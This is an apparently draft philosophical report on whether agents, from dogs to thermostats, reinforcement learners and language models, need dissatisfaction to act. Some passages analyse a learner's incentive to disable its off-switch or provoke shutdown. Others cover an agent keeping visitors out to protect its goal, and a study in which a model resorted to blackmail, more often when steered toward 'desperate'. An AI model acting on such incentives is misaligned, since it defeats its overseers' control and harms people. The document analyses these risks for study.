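Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, was in her sixties when doctors noticed that she needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery. Her hip had deteriorated badly without hurting. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, reported that she had felt little pain from cuts, burns and broken bones throughout her life. She had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires, and said she never panicked. She also had high levels of anandamide, a substance made by the body that affects pain and mood.

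The researchers found that a piece of DNA was missing near the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) later showed how losing this piece makes the gene less active.

Cameron worked, married and brought up children. If strong pain or anxiety normally made people act, one would expect her to have done much less. Her case therefore counts against the idea that ordinary life depends on large amounts of suffering, and lends some support to David Pearce's proposal that gradients of well-being could replace pain.

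The case of the woman who rarely feels pain or anxiety is weaker evidence against Locke, who counted every disquiet of mind as uneasiness. She may still feel hungry, bored or sorry for a friend. Leibniz could add that she may have many small promptings that no questionnaire would detect. To refute Locke, someone would have to show that no discomfort prompted a particular action of hers. Her calmness makes it more plausible that she sometimes acts without discomfort, but doesn't prove it, and she is only one person.

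Cameron sometimes noticed that her skin was burning only when she smelled it. People who have never felt any physical pain are often in more danger. In 2006 geneticists described a Pakistani boy who walked on burning coals and put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died after jumping off a roof, before he was fourteen. Cameron and the boy could both prefer an uninjured body to an injured one, but without pain they had less warning of injury. If Pearce's gradients of pleasure replaced pain, they would have to provide that warning.

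### Dogs that stopped trying

In Mises's account, a discontented man does nothing if he sees no way to help himself. In 1967 the American psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported very similar behaviour in dogs. They worked with three groups of eight. They held each dog in the first group in a harness and gave it 64 electric shocks, which it could stop by pressing a panel with its head. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but pressing its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

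The next day, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box with a low barrier across the middle. When the floor on one side gave a shock, the dog could escape by jumping over the barrier. Most dogs in the first and third groups soon learned to do this. But six of the eight dogs that couldn't control the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. Many lay down and whined until the shock ended.

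The experiment is convincing because the first two groups had received the same shocks for the same length of time, so pain alone can't explain the difference between them. Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs in the second group had learned that what they did made no difference to the shocks, and that they expected the same in the new box. The researchers called the result learned helplessness.

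In the terms used for the lost ring, the helpless dogs had come to treat p₁ and p₀ as equal. V was large because a shock is very unpleasant, but their expected gain from jumping was (p₁ − p₀) × V = 0. This is good evidence that discomfort doesn't produce action by itself, and it fits the efficacy condition very well. An agent stops acting when it expects to make no difference, even if that expectation is wrong, as it was for these dogs, who could have escaped the shock by jumping.

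### The revision of 2016

Some fifty years later, Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the explanation backwards. *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) argues that passivity is the default response to a long series of shocks, and that what animals learn is that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the mechanism. Prolonged shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, which release the chemical messenger serotonin. This makes the animal passive and more fearful. If the animal can stop the shocks, circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect that it has control and reduce the activity of the brainstem cells.

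The best evidence for the revision comes from experiments on rats that Maier and his colleagues published in 2005 and 2008. In the first, they switched off part of the prefrontal cortex while rats turned a wheel to stop shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later behaved as if they had never had control. In the second, they activated the same region while rats received shocks they could not stop, and those rats later escaped shocks normally. Neither intervention changed how much control the rats had, so the usual effect of control depended on what happened in the prefrontal cortex.

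This changes what the dog experiments show about expectation. On the original theory, a dog gives up because it has come to believe that nothing it does matters, but on the revised theory, shocks can make a dog passive by acting on its brainstem, without any such belief. Detecting control also has a more active role in the revised theory, because it keeps the animal trying.

Passivity is the default only after prolonged shocks. A dog that has never had a shock doesn't wait for evidence that jumping works before it acts, but runs about until it happens to cross the barrier. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes the same order of events in fish, which struggle at first and become still when they can't escape. An animal therefore seems able to begin trying with no settled opinion about what will work, as long as it hasn't learned or suffered enough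 to stop. This is consistent with the weakest version of the efficacy condition, that the agent must not take success to be impossible. However, it is limited evidence about belief, because a fish may have no opinion about whether struggling will work.

### Control and effort in people

Researchers have repeated the helplessness experiments in people, with milder methods. The zebrafish review also describes an early experiment in which one group could stop an unpleasant noise by pushing a button, while another group's button did nothing. Later, when the second group could stop a noise, they didn't try. *Exposure to Unsolvable Anagrams Impairs Performance on the Iowa Gambling Task* attributes such results to a belief that situations are always uncontrollable, but it also notes that unsolvable tasks cause stress, which could harm later performance in other ways.

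*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* reports an experiment from 2021 that also tested recovery. After hearing repeated unpleasant sounds they couldn't control, participants did less to avoid a new one. When the researchers then gave them control in a new situation, their attempts at avoidance recovered. People whose behaviour changed more also had more activity in the part of the prefrontal cortex that the revised theory emphasises. This agrees with the animal work, although a brain scan can't show that the activity caused the recovery.

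Expected control also affects how hard people try when nothing unpleasant is happening. Romy Frömer and colleagues tested this in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (2021). They asked people to name the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning, which is difficult when the word "red" appears in green. Before each trial, a picture showed participants how much money they could win and whether winning depended on their performance. When it didn't, the computer gave rewards at random, at a similar overall rate.

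People did better when more money was at stake and when their performance determined whether they got it. Neither the size of the reward nor the chance of winning explains the second effect, because people cared about the money and won about as often whether or not the reward depended on performance. The difference that effort made, which is p₁ − p₀ in the inequality for the ring, did change.

The participants kept responding even when their performance made no difference to the money. They had agreed to take part and may have wanted to do the task properly, which they could do by pressing the right key even when it couldn't win them anything. Their behaviour is therefore not a counterexample to the efficacy condition.

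## Whether AI agents need anything like dissatisfaction

An experimenter can never be quite sure that a mouse or a person felt no discomfort. Simple artificial agents are easier to study because their designers can write down exactly what makes them act. Suppose a machine replaces the woman by the fire and must keep a room at 20 degrees on a freezing night, using a thermometer and a heater. Engineers could build it in at least five ways, each with something different in place of dissatisfaction.

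### Five ways to heat a room

A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the present state to one that meets its goal. If the goal is for a room to be at 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the planner might return the plan "run the heater for half an hour". If the room is already at 20, the shortest plan that works has no steps, so the heater stays off. A planner is the closest thing in computing to Mises's contented man, because it acts only if the present state differs from its goal.

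The room then cools, so the engineer might rewrite the goal as "the room is at 20 degrees at 10:00". At 9:00, with the room still at 20, a planner that can predict the cooling returns a plan to run the heater at 9:30. The engineer has changed only the baseline, from the room as it is to the room as it will be if the heater stays off. Gordon wanted to make the same change to Mises's account.

A thermostat makes no plans. It responds to the error, which is the difference between 20 degrees and the temperature T that it measures. A slightly more refined controller sets the heat in proportion to the error:

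heat = K × (20 − T)

Suppose K is 1 kilowatt per degree, it is 0 degrees outside, and the room loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the outside. Holding the room at 20 degrees then takes 2 kilowatts. But at 20 the error is zero, so the heater produces no heat and the room cools. It settles at about 18.2 degrees, where the heat coming in equals the heat going out. This controller keeps the heater running only while the room is too cold, much as Locke thought that people keep working only while something bothers them.

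Engineers usually solve this by adding a second term, which accumulates past errors. While the room is below 20, the accumulated sum grows and the heat increases with it. When the room reaches 20, the error is zero and the sum stops growing but keeps its value, so even a machine driven by error goes on supplying 2 kilowatts for as long as the room stays at 20.

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. Suppose it gets 1 for every minute the room is close to 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. It gradually learns how much future reward tends to follow each action in each situation, and it uses this to build a policy for choosing actions. It selects an action at every step, even if that action is leaving the heater alone, so it never rests in the way the planner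 does.

When the room is at 20, the learner might estimate that low heat will earn 9 points and no heat 6, so it chooses low heat. The lower value of the alternative takes the place of dissatisfaction, and the comparison doesn't include how good the room is now. Engineers also often switch off the learning once the policy is good enough and run it without a reward signal, and the heater still comes on at the right times.

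The fourth design comes from SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise anything. Such an agent has a target value, called an aspiration, and chooses its actions so that the average result it expects equals the target. Suppose its target is for the room to be at 20 degrees by ten o'clock, and it expects 16 degrees with the heater off and 24 with the heater on full. It can then achieve any average between 16 and 24, including its target.

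The agent could hit that average by tossing a coin between "off" and "full", but the room would be too cold or too hot every time. The project's researchers give a more alarming example, in which an agent that must restore the earth's average temperature randomises between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm can avoid this by choosing milder actions. If low heat leads to 19 degrees and medium heat to 22, the agent picks low heat with probability two thirds and medium heat with probability one third, which averages 20. For this agent, too much is as bad as too little, whereas a maximiser would always take more of whatever it counts.

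Active inference, the fifth design, is an approach from neuroscience in which preferences take the form of predictions. The agent's model gives a probability to everything it might observe, and the engineer expresses a preference for 20 degrees by making 20 the most probable reading. The agent then acts so as to make its observations unsurprising, where

surprise = −ln p(observation)

If the probabilities follow a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of one degree, a reading of 17 is (17 − 20)² ÷ 2 = 4.5 units more surprising than a reading of 20. The agent reduces this surprise by turning up the heater, which makes its prediction come true. This resembles Velleman's view that an intention is an expectation that causes its own fulfilment.

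An agent designed only to avoid surprise could learn to expect 17 degrees and leave the room cold. To make it heat the room, the engineer has to stop it from revising its prediction that the room will be warmer, and a prediction that stays fixed whatever the evidence works very much like a preference.

| Design | What takes the place of dissatisfaction | With the room at 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
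| Planner | The goal does not hold | Empty plan, unless the goal is about a later time |
| Controller | Error, or a sum of past errors | Can keep heating if it sums past errors |
| Reinforcement learner | The other actions have lower values | Selects the action with the highest value |
| Aspiration-based agent | The expected result is above or below the target | Acts if doing nothing would miss the target |
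| Active inference | Expected surprise | Acts if doing nothing would lead to surprising readings |

### Learners with internal needs

None of these machines has a body to look after. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a learner that does, and so revived Hull's idea of drive. Their agent has internal quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level. Drive is the distance between the agent's internal state and the ideal one, and reward is any reduction in drive:

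reward = drive before − drive after

If the ideal body temperature is 37 degrees and drive is the number of degrees away from it, warming up from 35 to 37 gives a reward of 2, cooling back down gives −2, and staying at 37 gives 0. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its total deviation from the ideal, provided it counts later rewards and deviations for less than earlier ones. Without that discount, an agent that stayed cold all day and warmed up at the last minute would get as much reward as one that warmed up immediately.

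This agent can act when its drive is zero, unlike a rat in Hull's formula. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an older experiment in which animals received alcohol every day after a signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect faded over eight days. When the signal then came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent also learned to start warming itself while its temperature was still ideal, because the drop that would otherwise follow carried a larger penalty.

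So even a machine designed solely to relieve deficits can act when it has none. Keramati and Gutkin also point out that drive can be read as surprise, where the ideal state is the one the animal most expects to be in. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends their theory, similarly treats both learning and choosing actions as ways of minimising surprise.

### Does it matter whether rewards are positive?

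A designer could give the learner a reward of 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, or 0 for a warm room and −1 for a cold one. The learner behaves the same way under both schemes, even though the second has no positive rewards and may seem to describe an agent that works only to avoid punishment.

Learners usually discount future rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a reward counts for nine tenths as much for each step of delay, so the total is

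R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 0.81R₃ + …

If we add a constant c to every reward for ever, the total rises by

c × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = c ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10c

This is the same for every policy and every starting point, so the best policy remains the best, as it did when we added a constant to the woman's utilities. Turning the first learner into the second means adding −1 to each reward, which lowers all its values by 10. Nobody watching the heater could tell which learner was running it. (The constant can matter while the machine is still learning, because some standard methods perform much worse when all the rewards shift.)

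The result changes if the agent can end the task and receive 0 from then on. If it gets 1 at every step whatever it does, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0, so it stays. If it gets −1 at every step, staying is worth −10, so it leaves at once. The constant matters here because it applies only to the steps before the end. If the designer also added it to all the zeros after the end, it would not affect the agent's choice. Designers use this effect when they give a robot −1 for every step it spends in a maze, so that it gets out quickly.

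The same thing could happen in the heated room. Suppose the window frames leak so badly that the room is always one degree too cold. A learner whose reward is minus the error gets −1 at every step and would do better to quit. A learner whose reward is 2 minus the error ranks the temperatures in the same order, but it gets 1 at every step and would do better to stay.

Switching a machine off also ends its task. If being off counts as 0 for ever and the discount factor is 0.9, a learner that gets 1 at every step loses 10 when someone switches it off. If it could disable the switch in one step, with a reward of −3 for that step, doing so would be worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. That is better than 0, so it has an incentive to do it. A learner that gets −1 at every step has the opposite incentive, and might even misbehave to get itself switched off. Both incentives follow from where the designer happened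 to set zero, and neither requires fear of death or weariness of life.

Designers could try to make being switched off worth exactly as much to the learner as carrying on. They would have to get that value right in every situation, and a learner indifferent to its switch also has no reason to keep the switch working. But the calculation applies only to agents that take shutdown into account. If nobody switched the learner off during training, its policy may not respond to the switch at all.

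### Whether a satisfied AI stops

Mises's contented man suggests that we could make AI safe simply by giving it a modest goal and letting it stop when the goal is met. This works for the planner that returns an empty plan, but it often fails for agents that reason with probabilities.

Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 if the room is at 20 degrees at midnight and 0 otherwise. At eleven the room is at 20 and the heater is on the right setting, so the machine estimates a 95 per cent chance of getting the reward. Somebody might still open the window, and locking it would raise the chance to 98 per cent. The thermometer might be faulty, and a second one would show whether the heater needed adjusting, which would raise the chance to 99 per cent. If these precautions have no drawbacks, a machine that maximises its expected reward will take them, then look for others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom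 made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It might go on counting them indefinitely, because it can never be certain that it has made enough.

The machine is not dissatisfied with anything about the present room. It acts to protect a good result or to become surer of it, and both are worthwhile by the inequality used for the lost ring, (p₁ − p₀) × V > c. The same inequality shows that a small penalty for acting can make the machine stop, as contentment was supposed to, but only while little is at stake. If each precaution deducts 0.02 points, locking the window is still worthwhile because it adds 0.03, but the second thermometer adds only 0.01, so the machine leaves it alone. If the warm room were worth 1,000 points instead of 1, the second thermometer would add 10, far more than the penalty.

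An aspiration-based agent offers a more thorough solution, since its target can itself be a probability. If the target is a 95 per cent chance of a warm room and the chance is already 95 per cent, adding a second thermometer would push the chance above the target. The target has to be exact, because a goal of "at least 95 per cent" would still allow the agent to raise the chance as high as it could.

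The researchers at SatisfIA have a broader argument for such goals. They doubt that anyone can write down a number that an AI could safely maximize. They also point out that usually only one or a few policies achieve the maximum, while a great many achieve a middling target, which leaves room to choose among them by other standards, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings.

An exact target can still produce odd behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent shops for apples, which come in packs of three. It can walk to the market or take the bus, which has a one in three chance of arriving too late. If its target is 3 apples on average, it could walk and buy one pack. It could equally well take the bus and, if it arrived in time, toss a coin to choose between one pack and two. That averages 4.5 apples when the bus is on time and 3 overall, but a shopper wouldn't think the plan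 sensible, because a third of the time the agent comes back with nothing.

The researchers note that a designer might be tempted to make the agent reduce this variation as well as hit the average. But asking for as little variation as possible would again give the agent a quantity to minimize, and so a reason to buy a second thermometer. An agent with an exact target also still has an incentive to protect its results. If a visitor is likely to open the window and lower the chance of a warm room to 60 per cent, the agent has a reason to keep the visitor out. It might also reach its target by burning the furniture, unless the designer has separately ruled that out.

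This design has two further limits. The agent is guaranteed to hit its target only if it predicts the effects of its actions correctly. The researchers also want people to write the decision rule by hand, so that its properties are known in advance. That rules out a single large neural network that has learned how to decide, and most of the agents that companies now sell are built around such networks.

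When the agent in the apple example gets home at the end of the day, it becomes inactive until someone gives it a new task. It stops even if the bus was late and it has no apples, because its designers defined the task as over at that point.

### Do machines act?

The report has so far used "agent" and "action" loosely, as engineers do. Some Austrian economists deny that machines act in Mises's sense. Wright (2025), in *Epistemic Scarcity*, uses Mises's method to argue that AI systems can't perform the core functions of economic coordination. Van Den Hauwe (2023), in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, argues more broadly that a machine without a will cannot be autonomous, and that without autonomy it "cannot pursue any goals". He thinks the human will arises from a system too complex to model mathematically, so nobody can build an artificial will.

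Even if Van Den Hauwe is right about the human will, it follows only that nobody can copy it. A chess program can select moves that lead to checkmate without such a copy. And if we may never say that machines pursue goals, we need another way to describe how a thermostat that compensates for a draught differs from a stone that warms up in the sun. Van Den Hauwe could say that the thermostat only behaves as if it had a goal. That may be true of the thermostat, but he would need to explain what is missing without just repeating that it has no will.

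Some of his remarks are also dated. He wrote that AI lacked even the natural intelligence of an arthropod, such as an insect or crab, but companies now use AI agents to write software and do research. His argument is about will, though, so better performance doesn't refute it.

The philosopher Emanuele Martinelli takes a more moderate position in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*. His minimal test for an agent is that it has internal states directed at an outcome and can act without outside intervention, so even a thermostat qualifies. Reactive agents, such as chess machines, rank higher because they can also find different ways to reach their goal as circumstances change, such as an opponent's strategy. Proactive agents can also give themselves new goals, like someone who suddenly leaves the office to walk by a lake. Martinelli thinks individual human beings are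 the only proactive agents in the economy. He denies that AI literally has a will, because its goals depend on the people who develop and use it.

Where goals come from matters to Martinelli's argument about entrepreneurs, but it doesn't settle whether machines act. He says employees are merely reactive in their economic role, since they pursue goals a boss has set. Yet a clerk who files a form because she was told to has certainly acted. If reactive agency is enough in her case, something other than the source of its goals must disqualify the chess machine.

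In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. The easiest way to predict a good chess program is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, since nobody could follow its calculations one by one. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat the same way, though doing so helps very little with prediction. Critics reply that whether a creature wants something should depend on what is going on inside it, not on how useful the assumption is to an observer.

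Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, put more weight on what happens inside. They treat agency as a matter of degree, along seven dimensions:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
- having goals
- assigning expected values to actions
- choosing between actions
- planning and monitoring oneself
- learning from results that differ from what one expected
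- doing all this without outside control

The larva of a sponge has a little agency, since it can swim towards light and find a place to settle, though it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a little, while a speck of dust blowing about the room has none. On this scale, a plain thermostat would come near the bottom, close to a motion-sensitive light switch, which has hardly any agency. The reinforcement learner would be well above the thermostat, because it assigns values to its actions and learns from its mistakes.

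Chai and Railton list affect among the extra capacities of more sophisticated agents rather than among the seven dimensions. They think chatbots lack both affect and a unified self. On their account, a machine can act without feeling dissatisfied, but it still has to evaluate its options, which comes close to ranked dissatisfaction.

Mises's followers can't easily avoid this conclusion if they adopt the formal reading. An article in Mises Daily describes action in his sense as a "purposeful attempt" either to remove a felt uneasiness or to exchange how things are for something "more satisfactory". The first alternative excludes any machine that feels nothing, but the second seems to include the reinforcement learner, unless "purposeful" or "satisfactory" already implies a feeling. Someone who answers critics by saying that uneasiness is purely formal can't then exclude machines for never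 feeling uneasy. He could appeal to consciousness instead, as Mises did when he defined action as conscious behaviour, but that is a different requirement.

### Emotion-like states in language models

Nobody thinks a heater controller feels cold, but large language models are a harder case. Developers train them first to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and then to answer as an assistant. The models often write as if they were enthusiastic or frustrated, and researchers have recently begun to study what happens inside them when they do.

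In the most detailed study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that they could look for elsewhere or add artificially.

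The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, when a user mentions taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changes the activity along several of the vectors.

To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every two of 64 activities, in both orders. They used its choices to score each activity with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

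The researchers then added the vectors while the model was reading about half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would pick an activity that had gained 212 points about 77 per cent of the time over one it had previously liked equally well. So the vectors can change the model's preferences.

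They also affect more serious choices. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that, in a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of cases without interference. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and the opposite adjustment reduced it to zero.

The "desperate" vector is probably the nearest thing to Locke's uneasiness that anyone has found in a machine, since it represents a state of distress and makes drastic behaviour more likely. But it affects what the model does rather than whether it acts, since a model in which "calm" is strong still produces an answer, usually one that doesn't involve blackmail. The "blissful" vector also draws the model towards activities, so these results give no special role to relief from something unpleasant. The preferences were measured by making the model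 choose A or B, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do if it could decline both.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people's emotional behaviour and driven by internal representations. They don't claim that it feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this goes too far. In their view, an emotion reorganises how someone thinks and acts, as well as affecting what they say. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they prepare to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross see no sign of such a reorganisation in the model, which carries out the same fixed sequence of computations for every piece of text it produces. They conclude that it has learned to represent emotion concepts.

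The demand for more evidence is fair, but the fixed computation may matter less than they suggest. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity from one moment to the next, but they point out that the model has access to its earlier representations as it writes. An emotion early in a long task could therefore still affect the model's later behavior. Researchers could test whether a desperate model attends to fewer parts of the text or settles on an answer after less deliberation. Goldenberg and Gross would accept such results, since they don't think an emotion needs a body or even conscious feeling.

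It is also unclear whose emotion the vectors represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. In one of Anthropic's own examples, the desperate person is plainly the user. The "desperate" vector becomes active just before the model replies to someone who has been out of work for 18 months and has received an eviction notice. Steering doesn't settle the question either, because a model needs the concept of desperation to predict text about desperate people, and strengthening that concept will naturally make it write like a desperate person. According to the paper, evidence for an emotion of the system's own would have to depend on what has happened to that system, and not be fully explained by the ideas about emotion in its training text.

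None of this shows whether a language model can suffer. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences, but they add that very little is known about what experience is or what produces it. Philosophers who think that a being's welfare consists in how it feels would first want to know whether a model feels anything. Those who think that welfare consists in getting what one wants might take a model's preferences more seriously, if those preferences proved stable and guided what it does when it has a free choice.

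The sign of a machine's rewards doesn't show whether its states are good or bad for it. If the task never ends, adding the same constant to every reward can make negative rewards positive without changing which policy is best. A system therefore need not be miserable because its rewards were all negative, or happy because they were all positive.

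## What AI agents must represent about the effects of their actions

A machine can heat a room without being dissatisfied with the cold, but it still has to switch on the heater rather than the lamp. When a person switches on the heater, Mises would say that she expects it to help. A machine could do so because it predicts that the room will get warmer, because doing so was rewarded in the past, or because the engineer who built it knew that the heater would warm the room.

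### When somebody rewires the heater

Suppose an electrician makes a mistake, and the heater now blows cold air. What happens next depends on how the machine came to use the heater.

A planner has a world model, an internal representation that it can use to predict the effects of its actions. The model might include the line "heater on for half an hour, room 3 degrees warmer". If someone changes this to "3 degrees colder", the planner's next plan for warming the room will leave the heater off, although it has never seen the heater cool a room. This prediction is the closest thing in a machine to Mises's expectation.

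Many reinforcement learners are model-free, meaning they store a value for each action without predicting what the action will do. The learner in the heated room valued low heat at 9 points and no heat at 6, and neither number includes information about temperature. Suppose low heat now earns only 2 points, no heat is still worth 6, and each attempt at low heat moves its value a tenth of the way towards 2. The learner keeps choosing low heat as its value falls to 8.3, 7.7, 7.1, 6.6 and 6.1, and leaves the heater off only after the sixth attempt, when the value reaches 5.7.

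The original difference between 9 and 6 corresponds to (p₁ − p₀) × V, the expected gain in the lost-ring inequality. But the learner doesn't separately estimate how likely the room is to get warm and how much a warm room is worth. It meets the efficacy condition if an agent only has to estimate that it will do better by acting, but not if the agent has to predict that the room will get warm.

A thermostat has neither predictions nor values. It follows the rule "below 20 degrees, heater on", so if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would go on cooling the room all night. The rule worked before because the engineer who chose it knew what heaters do, so the expectation was the engineer's. A learner is in much the same position once its engineers switch off the learning, because its values are then as fixed as the thermostat's rule.

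### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

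Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and it ends up where it was heading only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knew about the change would head left in order to end up on the right.

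Martinelli counted even a thermostat as an agent, but Kenton and colleagues don't, because an existing thermostat would not adapt to a heater rewired to cool. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same goes for a reinforcement learner, whose finished policy would keep using the rewired heater but would learn to leave it off if the engineers retrained it with that heater. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

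This definition captures much of the efficacy condition without mentioning belief. Someone who acts because she expects a certain effect would usually act differently if she learned that the effect had changed. The definition also allows for mistaken expectations. Mises's peasant performs magical rites that do nothing for his crops, but he would presumably stop if he became convinced that they ruined the harvest.

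Large language models are harder to classify. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before releasing it, so it resembles the learner whose training is over. Yet if a user tells it that the heater now blows cold air, it will probably recommend leaving the heater off. Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy is "in general" not an agent, so one that can adapt to new information without further training could still count as an agent.

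### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They start with a possible goal, such as keeping the room warm, and find the most random policy that reaches each attainable level of success. Each policy models a system that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and has no other tendencies. The better the best of these models predicts what a system does, the more goal-directed the system is.

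Suppose a machine has two options every hour, heating or not heating, and only one of them is right for keeping the room warm. Guessing at random would give each option a probability of ½, so we can score the best model by the average of

ln(probability it gave to the machine's choice) − ln(½)

A machine that always chooses correctly scores 0.69. One that is right 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.19, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

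If neither option affects the temperature, every policy is equally successful. The most random policy is then a coin toss, and the machine scores 0 whatever it does. The measure therefore counts behavior as goal-directed only if it can really affect the outcome, whether or not the agent expects it to. By this measure, the peasant's rites are not directed at a rich crop unless we calculate the score for the world as he believes it to be. This makes the measure a poor guide to what people are trying to do when they are wrong about their means.

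### Adapting to change

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine can behave intelligently without an internal model, because the world is its own best model and the machine can look at it again after each action. Several recent theorems set limits on this view.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if its regret stays low under a large enough set of changes in how those surroundings work. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. If the agent always does as well as possible, the model is exact.

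The heater example suggests why this might be true. If someone rewires the heater, the machine should stop using it when the room is cold. If someone puts ice on the thermometer, the machine should ignore the low reading. To get both cases right, the machine has to treat the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading as different things, and respond as if the first causes the second.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

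In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the surroundings fixed and varied the goals instead. They assumed a world with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals can be sequences of steps, such as "reach the door, then the window", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short of the best.

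Given these assumptions, they showed how to work out the effects of actions from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an old heater starts 7 times out of 10. We don't know this, but we can consult a competent agent. We give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the heater start at most k times in 10 attempts, or press a red button and then have the heater start more than k times. The buttons don't affect the heater. They only commit the agent to one of the alternatives, so a perfect agent presses the button for the more likely one.

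| k | Chance of at most k starts | Chance of more than k starts | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The agent switches from red to green when k reaches 7, so we can infer that the heater starts about 7 times in 10. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the chances are close, but not when they are far apart. Repeating this for every action and result gives a full model of the world.

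If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.7 and an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible (δ = 0.1), the estimate is within about 10 percentage points of the truth when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and within about 3 when it can handle goals of 501 steps. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of 501 steps can still give an estimate within about 9 points. So even modest success at very long tasks requires accurate information about what actions do.

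Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the paper's assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What competence leaves open

The result doesn't extend to agents that have only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that, even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, we can't use its choices to put useful limits on how likely any particular result is. An agent that wants the room to be warm at the very next step will turn on the heater whether the chance of warmth is 90 per cent with the heater and 80 without, or 2 per cent with it and 1 without. This matches the weak form of the efficacy condition, under which the woman who lost her ring needs only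 to think that p₁ is greater than p₀.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say that the policy encodes the model, but they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An enormous table could list the right button for every goal. We could work out from it how often the heater starts, but looking up an answer in it involves no prediction. The efficacy condition is about what an agent expects, so showing that an agent meets it would require evidence that the information guides the agent's choices as an expectation would.

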